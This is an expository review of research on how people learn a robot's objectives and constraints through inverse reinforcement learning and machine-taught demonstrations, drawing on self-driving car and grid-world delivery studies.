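# How people come to understand a robot partner's objectives and constraints

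## What a person has to learn about a robot partner

Human–robot interaction studies how people and robots work with and around each other. One problem in the field is that a robot can do its own part well and still be a poor partner if the person beside it cannot predict what it will do next. To predict this, the person needs some idea of what the robot is trying to achieve, how it trades one aim against another, which jobs it leaves to its partner, and what it cannot or must not do.

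Suppose a person and a wheeled robot deliver parcels across a muddy yard. The person waits at the loading dock, expecting the robot to drive straight there, but the robot is programmed to put avoiding mud ahead of a short route, so it goes the long way round and the truck leaves late. A heavy crate sits untouched all morning because the person doesn't know that the robot leaves crates to its partner. Then the person puts a parcel on a shelf above the reach of the robot's arm, and the work stops. These problems happened because the person didn't know how the robot weighs mud against distance, which tasks it does and what it can't reach, not because the robot was faulty.

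*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes the same failure in a self-driving car. The car has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn. Speeding up to merge in front of another vehicle would be unsafe, so the car brakes hard and merges behind it. A passenger who knows that this car prioritizes safety far above efficiency will expect the braking, but one who doesn't know this may be frightened.

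### The robot as a maximiser of reward

Researchers usually describe the robot's task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making one decision after another. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects the decision, such as where the delivery robot is, whether it holds the parcel, and where the mud is. The *actions* are what the robot can do from there, such as moving one square or picking something up. The *transitions* give the effect of each action on the state, with probabilities where the effect is uncertain. The *reward* is the number the robot receives at each step. The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its value. The robot's policy is its rule for what to do in every state, and the best policy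 has the highest expected total of discounted reward.

The rule that hands out the rewards, the reward function, tends to have a simple form:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a feature that the function counts, and each w is the weight on that feature. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) uses grid games for experiments. In one of them, a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 for every patch of mud it crosses. (This example leaves out the discount and a third feature, recharging the battery.) Suppose the straight route takes four steps and crosses one patch. It scores 4 × (−1) + 1 × (−3) = −7. A dry detour that adds two steps scores −6, so the robot takes the detour. If a fence makes the detour add four steps instead, it scores −8, and the robot drives through the mud.

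The robot's weights were the same both times, but its behaviour was opposite. Someone who had learned that "the robot avoids mud" would be right before the fence went up and wrong afterwards. Learning that the robot treats a patch of mud as about as bad as three steps would let them predict its route in both yards, and probably in the next one too. This is why Huang and colleagues want people to learn the objective rather than a list of things the robot does. People need only a working sense of the trade-offs, not the equation. The absolute numbers don't matter either, because weights of −10 and −30 would produce exactly the same routes as −1 and −3.

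Both Huang and colleagues and Lee assume that the person already knows the features and lacks only the weights. In a laboratory, the instructions can explain the features. In a real yard, a newcomer may not realise that mud matters, and may conclude that the robot is avoiding the shade. Huang and colleagues point out that the linear formula loses no generality in principle, because a feature can be as complicated as one likes. But the person is then assumed to know those complicated features beforehand.

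### Limits and preferences

A weight expresses a soft preference, which the robot will trade off against other goals. A robot that prefers to avoid mud will still cross it if the detour is long enough. Constraints are hard limits that the robot does not trade off. Some are rules it must not break, such as keeping out of the fire lane however long the way round. Others come from physical inability, such as an arm that cannot reach the high shelf, or from the division of work between the partners.

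A decision process represents inability, rules and the division of work in different ways. Inability appears in the actions and transitions, since the action either does not exist or does not have the desired effect. A rule removes an action that the robot could physically perform, or attaches a penalty so large that nothing outweighs it. A division of work requires the two-player version, in which one joint reward function scores both partners' actions, because a model with a single actor cannot represent it.

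A robot's rules, physical limits and preferences can be hard to tell apart by watching it. A robot that has driven round the same strip of ground ten times may be obeying a rule, may be unable to climb the kerb, or may strongly prefer to avoid that ground. Making the detour much longer could reveal a preference, because at some point the robot would cross the strip instead, but it would not show whether a rule or the kerb was stopping the robot. The partner should respond differently in each case. If the robot can't climb the kerb, the partner should carry the parcel over it. If a rule forbids crossing, the partner should ask someone to lift the rule. If the robot only prefers to avoid the strip, the partner should leave it alone, because the preference will give way when circumstances change.

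Scalise (2017), in *Human-Centered Design of Robot Explanations*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, proposes using language to convey hard constraints and demonstrations to convey soft ones. Scalise uses "hard constraints" for the robot's goals, such as which block to pick up, and "soft constraints" for the rules it follows on the way. The fire lane would therefore count as a soft constraint and be taught by demonstration, even though an onlooker can watch ten detours and still be unsure what they mean. The proposal looks more sensible with the terms as defined above, because a prohibition can be stated in one sentence, whereas a trade-off can be seen in the robot's choices.

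Even a simple fact can be worded unclearly, though. Scalise had 100 people online write instructions for a partner sitting opposite to pick out one of 15 coloured blocks on a table, then had other people use the instructions to choose the block. Fifty-eight per cent of the instructions used directions that depend on viewpoint ("on the right"), and more than half of those didn't specify the viewpoint. Readers were slower and less accurate with the viewpoint-dependent instructions than with the rest.

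### Working back from behaviour to aims

A person watching a robot has to solve its planning problem in reverse, by inferring the weights from the behaviour they produce. In machine learning this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Researchers first applied IRL to robots learning what humans want, but here the human is learning the robot's objectives.

In the yard, when the robot takes a two-step detour around a patch of mud, the observer can infer that its penalty for crossing mud is at least two steps. When it drives through mud because the detour would add four steps, the penalty is at most four. These bounds on the weights fit the true penalty of three, but they also fit 2.5 and 3.7. Some scenes give no bound. Huang and colleagues note that a car alone on a highway keeps to its lane at the speed limit whatever its trade-off between efficiency and distance from other cars.

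Do people reason like this? The best evidence comes from cognitive science, and most of it concerns animated figures and puppets. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built a model of an observer who assumes that an agent plans roughly rationally, and who then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

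The first term on the right is the probability of these actions if the agent had that goal. A "roughly" rational agent is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one, and a single parameter sets how reliably it does.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched an "alien", a small circle, move through a maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall and others had a wall with a gap. When the alien walked around a wall that had a gap, people rated the goal on the short route through the gap as less likely. An alien heading for that goal would have gone through the gap, so people were using a counterfactual, an action they would have expected but did not see. The best version of the model correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings.

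That figure does not clearly favour the planning model, because a crude rule, that the alien's goal is whatever it last moved towards, scored 0.96. In a second experiment, where another 16 people judged the alien's earlier goals in hindsight, the model scored 0.95 and the rule 0.91. The gap was large only in the third experiment, where 23 people saw up to four complete paths and then predicted the alien's route from a new starting point. The planning model scored 0.96 and an extended form of the rule scored 0.54. The third result matters most here because a robot's partner mostly needs to predict behaviour in new situations. However, the best-scoring version of the planning model differed between experiments. In the first two it allowed the goal to change along the way, and in the third it allowed a stop on the way to a fixed goal. Baker and colleagues had also told everyone beforehand that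 the figures were intelligent.

Observers infer preferences as well as goals. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that from early childhood people expect others to maximise reward minus cost. In one of their studies, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, and cookies when the cookies were nearer. Although the puppet had taken each snack once, the children allowed for the distance and concluded that it preferred crackers. An observer in the yard similarly has to allow for the length of the detour.

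In another of their studies, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked both equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet could not climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. So people can infer a physical inability from behaviour, but these children could do it only because they already knew what each puppet liked. Someone new to a robot knows neither its preferences nor its limits, and has to work out both from the same few actions.

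Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, treats this ambiguity as the central difficulty. A friend who doesn't turn up for coffee may have lost track of time, mistaken the date or gone to the café's other branch. Observers have to weigh several possible explanations against each other. He adds that ordinary reward functions represent the structure of desires poorly, because a person may want coffee only after eating, or only with sugar. Work rules are often conditional in the same way, such as fetching the screws only once the panel is flat.

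A robot built on a reward function should in one respect be easier to read than a person. The naïve utility calculus is an account of how people think others act. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues are clear that real human choices often depart from it, whereas such a robot approximately follows it. It is less certain whether people apply the same thinking to robots. Lee had two coders sort 47 comments from people who had watched a simulated agent play grid games. One coder judged 25 comments to resemble inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and 7 to be imitation, meaning that the person was memorising moves to copy. The other coder's counts were 27 and 9. The rest were unclear. These results lean towards IRL, but the tutorial had explained that a weighted set of features decided the score, which may well have led people to look for weights.

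### Finding out, and checking what was learned

A person can learn about a robot partner by watching it, being told about it, or working with it. Watching requires no shared vocabulary and shows how the robot makes trade-offs, but it only works if the right situations come up. An explanation in numbers, logic or ordinary words is quick and can cover situations that have never occurred, but the listener still has to work out what the robot will do. Working with the robot lets the person try something and see how it responds. This shows how the two divide the work in a way that watching alone can't, but mistakes happen during the actual task.

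To compare the routes to understanding, experimenters need a way to measure it. The most direct way is to show the person a new situation and ask them to predict what the robot will do. Counting exact matches treats a near miss like a wild guess, so many studies use regret, the reward of the best possible behaviour minus the reward of the behaviour the person predicted. Someone who expects the robot to go through the mud when the two-step detour is open has a regret of −6 − (−7) = 1. Lee rescales the weights, and on that scale one needless mud crossing in the delivery game gives a regret of 0.64. Regret misses wrong predictions when two routes have equal rewards, even though such a mistake could leave the person standing in the robot's way.

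When a person and a robot work together, the team's score measures what an employer would care about, but it combines the person's understanding with their skill and the robot's ability to compensate for them. A suite of four assessments tests a person's understanding of the reward function more directly. Experimenters can also ask people whether they understand.

Asking people how well they understand a robot is easy, but their answers alone are weak evidence of what they have learned. Lee taught people two grid games, either with demonstrations alone or with a fuller course that added tests, feedback and remedial examples. Mean regret was 0.42 after the demonstrations and 0.24 after the full course, yet the groups' ratings of their own understanding, on a five-point scale, did not differ significantly. The ratings did reflect how hard each game was. People rated their understanding at 3.90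 for the easier game and 3.34 for the harder one, and their regret was also lower on the easier one.

In a follow-up experiment, Lee gave some people the robot's weights as a bar chart and as numbers, and kept the numbers on the screen throughout. They rated this as less frustrating, confusing and taxing than the full course, but their predictions were worse, with a mean regret of 0.66 against 0.24 for the full course. They may have found it less frustrating partly because reading a list of weights, unlike taking a test, never showed them that they were wrong. One person who had taken the full course complained, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong."

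## A simulated car that chooses which manoeuvres to show

A passenger can learn what a self-driving car prioritises by riding in it, but this could take days because the car would drive the same way for most of a journey whatever its weights were. Huang and colleagues wanted to speed this up with a training session in a simulator. Before the first ride, the passenger would watch a few clips of the car driving, and an algorithm would choose the clips that revealed most about the weights. This is a form of machine teaching, in which a teacher who already knows the answer picks the examples most likely to lead a particular learner to it.

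Even in a tiny world, what an onlooker learns from a robot depends on the scene. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a doctoral thesis that covers the car studies, describes a robot on a grid with one goal worth 10 points, another worth 1, and grey squares that subtract 10. If the robot starts beside the better goal, it steps onto it and the onlooker learns nothing about the grey squares. If it starts beside the poorer goal and goes all the way round the grey squares to reach the better one, the onlooker learns that the better goal is worth much more and that grey squares are bad.

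The car drives on a simulated three-lane highway with one other vehicle. It always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and its goal is either to merge right or to drive forward. Huang and colleagues varied the other vehicle's lane, distance, speed and acceleration to produce 21,216 scenes of four kinds.

| Kind of scene | Scenes | Possible manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Merging: the other vehicle is in the right lane, where the car has to go | 3,536 | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
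| Braking: the other vehicle is ahead in the car's lane | 1,768 | Stay behind, or change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating: the other vehicle is behind in the car's lane | 1,768 | Change lanes, or speed up |
| Other: the two vehicles do not affect each other | 14,144 | Merge or drive on unhindered |

Two thirds of the scenes are in the last row and show almost nothing about the car's trade-offs.

The reward function has five features, weighted as follows: closeness to the other vehicle (−64), acceleration (−0.1), departure from the starting speed (−1), turning (−0.1) and distance from the goal (−0.5). The first weight looks so large partly because Huang and colleagues rescaled only the other four features to run from 0 to 1. They describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about other traffic. It merges in front in some scenes and behind in others.

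### Choosing clips for a perfect observer

To choose clips, the algorithm needs a model of the person watching. The modelled observer starts with about 1,000 candidate sets of weights, including the true set, and considers them all equally likely. After each clip the observer applies Bayes' rule, as in Baker and colleagues' model, but to weights instead of goals:

P(w | path₁, …, pathₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(path₁ | w) × … × P(pathₙ | w)

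P(path | w) is how likely the observer thinks the car would be to take that path if it had weights w. The learner models that Huang and colleagues compared differ only in this term.

For every scene, the algorithm works out the car's best path and calculates how strongly the observer would believe in the true weights after seeing it. It picks the scene that makes this belief strongest, updates the observer's beliefs, and goes through all the scenes again. It stops after ten clips, or sooner if no further clip would help.

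This method is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next clip each time and never revisits earlier choices. Greedy methods can miss good combinations, but this one comes close to the best possible sequence when the observer eliminates candidates outright, because each clip rules out the same candidates wherever it appears in the sequence and no clip restores a candidate. If the first clip ruled out 900 of 1,000 candidates, belief in the true weights would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and a second clip that left only ten would raise it to 10 per cent.

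The simplest observer makes no mistakes. Under this exact inference, P(path | w) is 1 if no other path would score higher under w, and 0 otherwise. In the muddy yard, a two-step detour was consistent with many possible penalties for mud. A car's path can vary much more finely, and slightly different weights tend to produce slightly different curves. The algorithm found one scene in which every other candidate set of weights would have produced a path that differed at least slightly. An exact observer can identify the true weights from that clip alone, so the algorithm stops there.

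A person could not learn this way, because they would have to notice tiny differences in the car's path and know the best path under each of the other candidates. The choice of clips also hardly matters under the exact model, because an exact observer learned the weights perfectly from every sequence Huang and colleagues tried, including one of random scenes.

### Allowing for mistakes

Huang and colleagues therefore modelled observers who tolerate some difference, d, between the path they see and the path a candidate objective would have produced. They varied how the observers measure d and what they do with it.

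A deterministic observer discards a candidate if d exceeds a threshold, τ. A probabilistic observer keeps every candidate but multiplies its probability by e^(−λd), so candidates become less likely the further their paths are from the one shown.

The observer can measure the difference by reward, by path or by manoeuvre:

- Distance by reward is the regret of the shown path under the candidate's own weights. This observer has trouble telling a nearly optimal path from the best one. The probabilistic version has the same formula as maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method in which the demonstrator makes the mistakes instead of the observer.
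- Distance by path is the average gap between the car's positions on the two paths at each moment. This observer confuses paths that look alike.
- Distance by manoeuvre, which Huang and colleagues call strategy, is zero if the car makes the same manoeuvre on both paths and infinite if it does not. This observer notices whether the car merged in front or behind, and nothing finer.

An infinite distance eliminates a candidate under both the deterministic and the probabilistic rule, so the two versions of the last model are identical and five approximate models remain.

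Huang and colleagues chose the settings τ and λ without using measurements of people. They tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept the value that led the algorithm to show the largest number of different clips, as long as the clips after the first raised belief in the true weights by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people can learn, but not everything from one clip. This is sensible, but it means that before anyone had watched a clip, they had built the models on the assumption that people would need several.

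### What people learned from the clips

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person watched clips chosen for the exact observer or for one of the five approximate observers. The researchers excluded 30 people who could not name the car's two possible goals afterwards, leaving 161, or about 27 per group.

People can't easily write down a set of weights, or drive the way they think somebody else would. So participants saw six new scenes with four possible paths in each, two for each manoeuvre, and chose the path they thought best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored minus the rating.

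The group whose clips came from the deterministic model that measured distance by path did best, and beat the exact-inference group (p = 0.025). Most of the groups shown clips from the other approximate models did little better than the exact-inference group, although they saw more clips. The number of clips barely correlated with performance (r = 0.03), so the best group's advantage probably did not come from seeing more of them.

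People may judge a possible driving style by whether it would produce driving similar to what they saw, rather than by working out how well the path they saw would score under that style. They also seem to notice more than which manoeuvre the car makes. Huang and colleagues point out that merging behind another car with plenty of room gives quite a different impression of the driver from merging with very little.

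However, the choice of distance had only a borderline effect overall (p = 0.07), and deterministic and probabilistic models did about equally well. Huang and colleagues also used the results to pick the best of five models, then compared it with exact inference. A standard correction for five comparisons would require p below 0.01, and the result was p = 0.025. Distance by path was partly expected to win, because earlier simulations had favoured it: observers who learned in other ways also learned from those clips. Still, the study is stronger evidence that people learn poorly from a single clip than that they learn by this particular rule.

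The clips also did not make people experts. The averages Huang and colleagues plot all lie between −2.5 and 1.5 on a scale from −7 to 7.

### Seeing both manoeuvres

To compare chosen clips with random ones, Huang and colleagues recruited 33 more people, kept 28, and showed them eight random scenes, the most that any algorithm had chosen. On average, fewer than three of eight random scenes would involve interaction with the other vehicle. Even so, people who saw the best algorithm's clips did not do significantly better than those who saw random scenes (p = 0.23), and people who saw the single clip chosen for exact observers seemed to do worse.

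To avoid an unusually good or bad random sequence, Huang and colleagues generated 1,000, ranked them by how well an exact observer would learn from each, and used the middle one. This may not have helped much. An exact observer learned perfectly from their random sequence, so if it was the middle one, the same observer would have learned perfectly from at least half of the 1,000.

The results for individual test scenes were more informative than the averages. People tended to do well on a manoeuvre if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than people who had seen neither. People who saw the car cut in front of another vehicle, but never saw it merge behind one, tended to think that it always cut in front, which is the same mistake as concluding that "the robot avoids mud".

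Huang and colleagues turned this into a count of helpful clips. If a person had seen the tested manoeuvre, the count was the number of examples of it they had seen. If not, it was minus the number of examples of the opposite manoeuvre, so two clips of merging behind and none of merging in front gave −2 for a test of merging in front. This count correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83). The correlation uses each group's average score on each test scene, which hides the variation between individuals, and Huang and colleagues devised the count after noticing the pattern. But it is much stronger than anything else in the study, and it explains why the total number of clips made no difference, since more clips of the same manoeuvre can strengthen the wrong belief.

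They then changed the algorithm to cover every type of manoeuvre. It chooses clips as before until no further clip would raise belief in the true weights by much, then adds clips of the missing manoeuvres, using the most informative scene for each. They recruited another 63 people and kept 53. One group saw clips from the new algorithm, and the other saw one random scene for each of the eight types of manoeuvre in the table. The group that saw the algorithm's clips did significantly better than the earlier group that had watched eight random scenes (p = 0.049), but the other new group did not (p = 0.159).

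Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage and a good model of the observer are both needed. The evidence for this is thin. They acknowledge that the 0.049 does not allow for multiple comparisons. One result just under 0.05 and another above it do not show that the two groups differed from each other, and the paper gives no direct comparison between them. The overall effect of coverage was borderline at best. The paper reports it as F(1, 107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07, but an F of that size corresponds to a p of about 0.18. (The 0.07 would be right if 1.82 were a t statistic.)

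The test also favoured coverage, because it gave equal weight to each of the six manoeuvres in the first three rows of the table. Anyone who had seen only one manoeuvre of a pair was also tested on the other. On a real road, a passenger who thinks the car always merges behind will usually be right if it nearly always does.

It is unknown how far the results extend to other cars, since every participant learned the same reward function. A very timid car might rarely merge in front of another car, which would leave few scenes of that manoeuvre to show. The method also requires a car that acts optimally under a known reward function, and Huang notes that policies trained by imitation or reinforcement learning are not guaranteed to do so.

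### What the 2019 version added

In the journal version, Huang and colleagues examined what happens when the model of the observer is wrong. They used simulated observers and the ratings they had already collected.

One assumption was that the observer knows which features matter. In Huang's thesis, observers who ignored either acceleration or turning learned much less. Leaving out a feature changed the car's best path in half of the teaching scenes, and changed the manoeuvre itself in 21 per cent of them for acceleration and 14 per cent for turning. An exact observer who ignores a feature does especially badly, because the path shown is no longer the best one under the correct weights for the remaining features, so the observer eliminates those weights.

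When the simulated observers ignored acceleration, the clips chosen with the deterministic path-distance model worked best, as they had with real people. Huang suggests that the participants may also have overlooked acceleration, which is harder to notice in a video than in a driving simulator that moves. A passenger in a real car would feel the braking, so video clips may be a poor way to teach that part of the reward function.

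Observers learned as well as before when they also considered a feature that was not part of the car's objective. But the scoring was lenient, because any weight on the extra feature counted as correct. A real passenger who believes that such a feature is part of the objective could still make wrong predictions.

Huang also varied how readily the observers rejected a candidate. Observers half as ready to do so as the algorithm assumed ended with almost no belief in the true weights, whichever clips they saw. Those twice as ready learned well from most of the chosen clips. Whether the teaching works therefore depends heavily on τ and λ, which Huang and colleagues set by a rule of thumb.

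People may also remember what the car did in similar scenes and expect it to do the same again. Huang combined this memory-based model with each of the earlier ones by taking the lower of the two likelihoods, so the combined model predicts that a person will expect a path only if it fits both the inferred weights and something the car has already done. Correlations with people's confidence ratings were 0.34 to 0.40 for the five original models, 0.40 for the memory model alone, and 0.40 to 0.61 for the combined models. Some improvement was likely because Huang tested the combination on the same ratings that had prompted the idea. The memory model also relied on hand-written categories of scene and manoeuvre.

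*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) provides independent evidence that people do not always infer weights. Lage and colleagues compared IRL with imitation, in which the learner expects an agent to repeat what it did in similar situations. In simulations, each kind of learner generally learned less well from examples chosen for the other kind. They then gave 147 people examples chosen for one approach or the other and asked them to predict an agent's actions in new situations. Some people saw an agent moving on a grid, and others saw one choosing drugs for simulated HIV patients, where the effects of an action are harder to follow. People's approach depended on the setting, and in some cases they predicted better when the examples matched their approach.

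If people learn in different ways, a single model of the observer will suit some of them badly. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, make this criticism of Huang and colleagues, who looked for the one model that worked best across everybody. They propose that the robot use each person's responses to work out how that person learns, and adjust its teaching as it goes. They tested this only in simulation and, for simplicity, assumed that a learner's response reveals exactly how likely they think each possibility is, which no passenger could report for 1,000 sets of weights.

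Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, also choose demonstrations based on what the user currently believes about the agent's reward. Huang and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the objective or verbal explanations to tell the passenger about the trade-offs directly. Lee used only demonstrations, but chose them based on the counterfactuals a learner would have in mind.

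## A delivery robot that picks demonstrations to narrow down its reward

Huang and colleagues' algorithm searched a list of candidate weights that had to include the true ones. Another method works out which weights a demonstration rules out without needing a list, then looks for the demonstrations that rule out the most. Lee adapted this method for human viewers, using the delivery game as the main example. The full game keeps the penalties of 3 points for mud and 1 point for each step, and adds a reward of 3.5 points for recharging the battery.

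### How one path bounds the weights

In the delivery game, a person watching the robot can't see its reward weights w, but can count the patches of mud it crosses, its recharges and its steps along a path. If μ is the list of these three counts, the path's total reward is w·μ, leaving out the discount.

If the viewer assumes that the robot took the best path available, that path must score at least as well as any alternative. Let μ* be the counts for the path shown and μ′ the counts for an alternative. Then:

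w·μ* ≥ w·μ′, which is the same as w·(μ* − μ′) ≥ 0

Since the viewer knows both sets of counts, this is a condition on the weights. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The condition keeps only the points on one side of a flat plane, so mathematicians call it a half-space condition.

Suppose the straight route takes six steps and crosses one patch of mud, and the robot takes a clean route of eight steps instead. Listing mud first, then recharges, then steps, the counts are:

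μ* − μ′ = (0, 0, 8) − (1, 0, 6) = (−1, 0, 2)

The condition becomes −w(mud) + 2w(step) ≥ 0. If a step has weight −1, the weight on mud must be −2 or lower. Mud is therefore at least as bad as two steps, which is the same bound as in the muddy yard example.

In another scene the clean route takes ten steps, and the robot drives through the mud. The difference is (1, 0, 6) − (0, 0, 10) = (1, 0, −4), so the weight on mud is −4 or higher, which means that crossing the mud is no worse than taking four extra steps. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a similar scene with two patches of mud. With these weights, driving straight is best there only if the robot gets the mud penalty once, because two penalties would subtract 6 points and the detour would subtract only 4.

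Neither scene contains a recharging station, so neither bounds the weight for recharging. If the robot would go two steps out of its way to recharge, but not four, that weight is between 2 and 4. A scene can also compare mud and recharging directly by offering two routes of equal length, one empty and the other with both a patch of mud and a station. The robot takes the second route and gains half a point. Its choice shows that the reward for recharging is at least as large as the penalty for mud.

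The *behaviour equivalence class* of a demonstration is the set of all weight vectors under which the path shown is optimal, which are those that satisfy every half-space condition. Because only the ratios between weights matter, Lee rescales each vector to a length of 1, which turns −3, 3.5 and −1 into about −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21. With three features, the possible vectors then cover the surface of a sphere, and each demonstration rules out part of that surface. The smaller the remaining area, the more the demonstration has revealed, at least to a viewer who draws every available conclusion.

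Tight bounds require scenes in which two routes are almost equally good. On a grid, two routes between the same squares always differ by an even number of steps, so scenes that trade one patch of mud against extra steps can at best show that its penalty is between two and four steps. Three patches in a row would carry a penalty of 9 points, so the robot would take an eight-step detour to avoid them but refuse a ten-step one. This puts the penalty for each patch between 2⅔ and 3⅓ steps. A computer can extract these bounds as easily as the first two, but a person would have to count the steps on both routes and divide by three.

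### The fewest demonstrations that give every bound

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the fewest demonstrations that would teach a learner everything it needs. They start from the behaviour equivalence class of a whole policy, meaning all the weights under which the robot's behaviour is optimal in every situation. A learner with any weights in this region can plan as well as the robot does, apart from degenerate cases such as weights that are all zero. The learner therefore needs only the bounds that form the edges of the region, not the exact weights.

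This turns the choice of demonstrations into a set-cover problem, a standard puzzle in computer science. Given many overlapping sets, the task is to pick the fewest that together contain every item. Here the items are the bounds, and each demonstration is a set of the bounds it gives. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

1. Find the robot's best policy, and the feature counts that would follow from each action in each state.
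2. Compare the best action in each state with every other action there, assuming that the robot behaves optimally afterwards. Each comparison gives a half-space condition.
3. Discard redundant conditions. If mud costs at least two steps, a separate bound of at least one step adds nothing.
4. Generate a demonstration from every possible starting point and list the bounds it gives.
5. Pick the demonstration that gives the most bounds still missing, and repeat until none are missing.

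The last step is greedy, so the result may not be the smallest possible set. This kind of greedy choice guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the bounds that the best set of the same size could give. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest set is NP-hard for a related machine learner, one that copies actions instead of inferring a reward function, so no known method can find it quickly in every case.

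Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features, using programs as the learners. Each demonstration showed a single action. SCOT chose about 17 demonstrations on average, in about a second, and the learner then chose a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of states. They compared it with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks whichever demonstration most reduces the estimated volume of the remaining region. With its most careful estimates, that method took nearly three hours and stopped after about eight demonstrations, and the learner still chose a wrong action in 18.6 per cent of states.

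A program can learn every bound in a demonstration from one viewing and never forget any of them, so a second example of the same bound would add nothing. SCOT therefore favours paths that show several bounds at once. A person may notice only one of the bounds, or may not know whether the robot turned off its route because of the mud or the recharging station. Without a second example, the person has no chance to learn what they missed.

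Brown and Niekum also built a learner that accounts for the teacher having chosen the demonstrations. If the teacher would have shown a different demonstration under other weights, the learner treats the absence of that demonstration as evidence against those weights. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random reward functions, it learned more efficiently than a standard learner. People who know that the robot is teaching them may reason this way too, but Lee's method models them as learning only from the paths they see.

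### Easier demonstrations first, with less clutter

Lee, Admoni and Simmons, in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), first tested whether people learn more from the demonstrations that SCOT ranks as most informative. They recruited 54 people online through Prolific and split them into three groups of 18, which saw demonstrations with low, medium or maximum information. They measured information by the area of reward weights that remained possible after the demonstrations.

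Everyone played three grid games. The delivery game had slightly different features from the version above. The robot earned 26 points for delivering the package, lost 3 for mud and 1 for each step, and could quit if a delivery would lose more points than it earned. In the second game the robot chose between two goals with different rewards, and in the third it could fetch a skateboard that reduced the points lost on later steps. The games showed mud and other objects as plain shapes and colours, so people couldn't guess from everyday experience that mud was bad.

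For each game, people watched two or three demonstrations, the number that SCOT needed. They then steered the robot through six new scenes, and an answer was correct if it earned the highest possible reward. People got 61 per cent right after maximum-information demonstrations, 65 per cent after medium and 67 per cent after low. The differences were not significant (p = 0.30), and with 18 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. But there was no sign that the maximum-information demonstrations gave people the advantage they would have given a perfect learner. The more information the demonstrations contained, the less informative people rated them (r = −0.28, p = 0.04). Mental effort did not differ significantly.

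In a second experiment, 108 new people saw five demonstrations per game. Lee and colleagues used the extra demonstrations for *scaffolding*, a term from education for support that helps a learner do something they can't yet do alone. They sorted all possible demonstrations (25,600 in the delivery game) by the area each one left, grouped them into six clusters, and picked examples from every other cluster. One group saw these in order from least to most informative, ending with the SCOT demonstrations. A second group saw the same sequence in reverse, and a third saw only highly informative demonstrations.

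Overall, the three groups did equally well (p = 0.98). Showing the sequence backwards made almost no difference. On the hardest tests, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations got 46 per cent right, against 34 per cent for those who had started with easy ones (p = 0.05). This may partly be because people imitated the demonstrations they had seen, since highly informative ones look most like the hardest tests.

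Lee and colleagues also varied how the demonstrations looked. Half the people saw scenes with little clutter, each as similar as possible to the one before, so that one extra patch of mud might be the only change when the robot switched routes. The other half saw cluttered scenes with little in common. The uncluttered, similar scenes raised scores on the hardest tests from 31 to 45 per cent (p < 0.001) but made no significant difference on the easier ones.

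Oddly, people who saw the clear scenes reported more mental effort (p = 0.03) and more puzzlement (p = 0.02). One likely reason is that they couldn't replay earlier demonstrations. Some mistook two nearly identical scenes for the same one and thought the robot had behaved inconsistently. One person recalled seeing two different outcomes at the same distance to the goal.

Lee later analysed the three games separately and found that both effects on the hardest tests came from the skateboard game. In that game, clear scenes raised the score from 33 to 62 per cent, and showing only highly informative demonstrations raised it from 39 to 61 per cent. The other two games showed no significant difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that either technique would help someone learn how a robot weighs mud against distance.

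The measure of information did predict which tests people would find hard. If a wide range of weights leads to the correct path, a person with only a rough idea of the weights will probably predict it. Across both experiments, people got 89 per cent of the easy tests right, 68 per cent of the medium ones and 36 per cent of the hard ones. In theory, the five demonstrations in the second experiment contained all the information needed for every test, but no group averaged above 50 per cent on the hard ones.

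The measure was less reliable for judging what people could learn from a demonstration. When mud made a delivery not worth making, the robot quit at once. Quitting often gives a single bound and leaves half the sphere, so the algorithm treated it as an easy demonstration, but people in pilot tests found it hard to understand. Lee suggests they were looking for how the robot would do the job and didn't ask whether it would do it at all. The researchers kept these scenes from appearing early in the sequence and removed quitting from later games.

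The number of demonstrations may also affect how people learn. In the comments that Lee's two coders sorted, 32 per cent of those from the first experiment resembled inverse reinforcement learning, compared with 68 per cent from the second, where people saw more examples. The share that resembled memorising moves fell from 27 to 12 per cent. The comments were few, but the pattern suggests that minimal sets have another drawback, because people who see very few examples may copy what they saw instead of working out the trade-off behind it.

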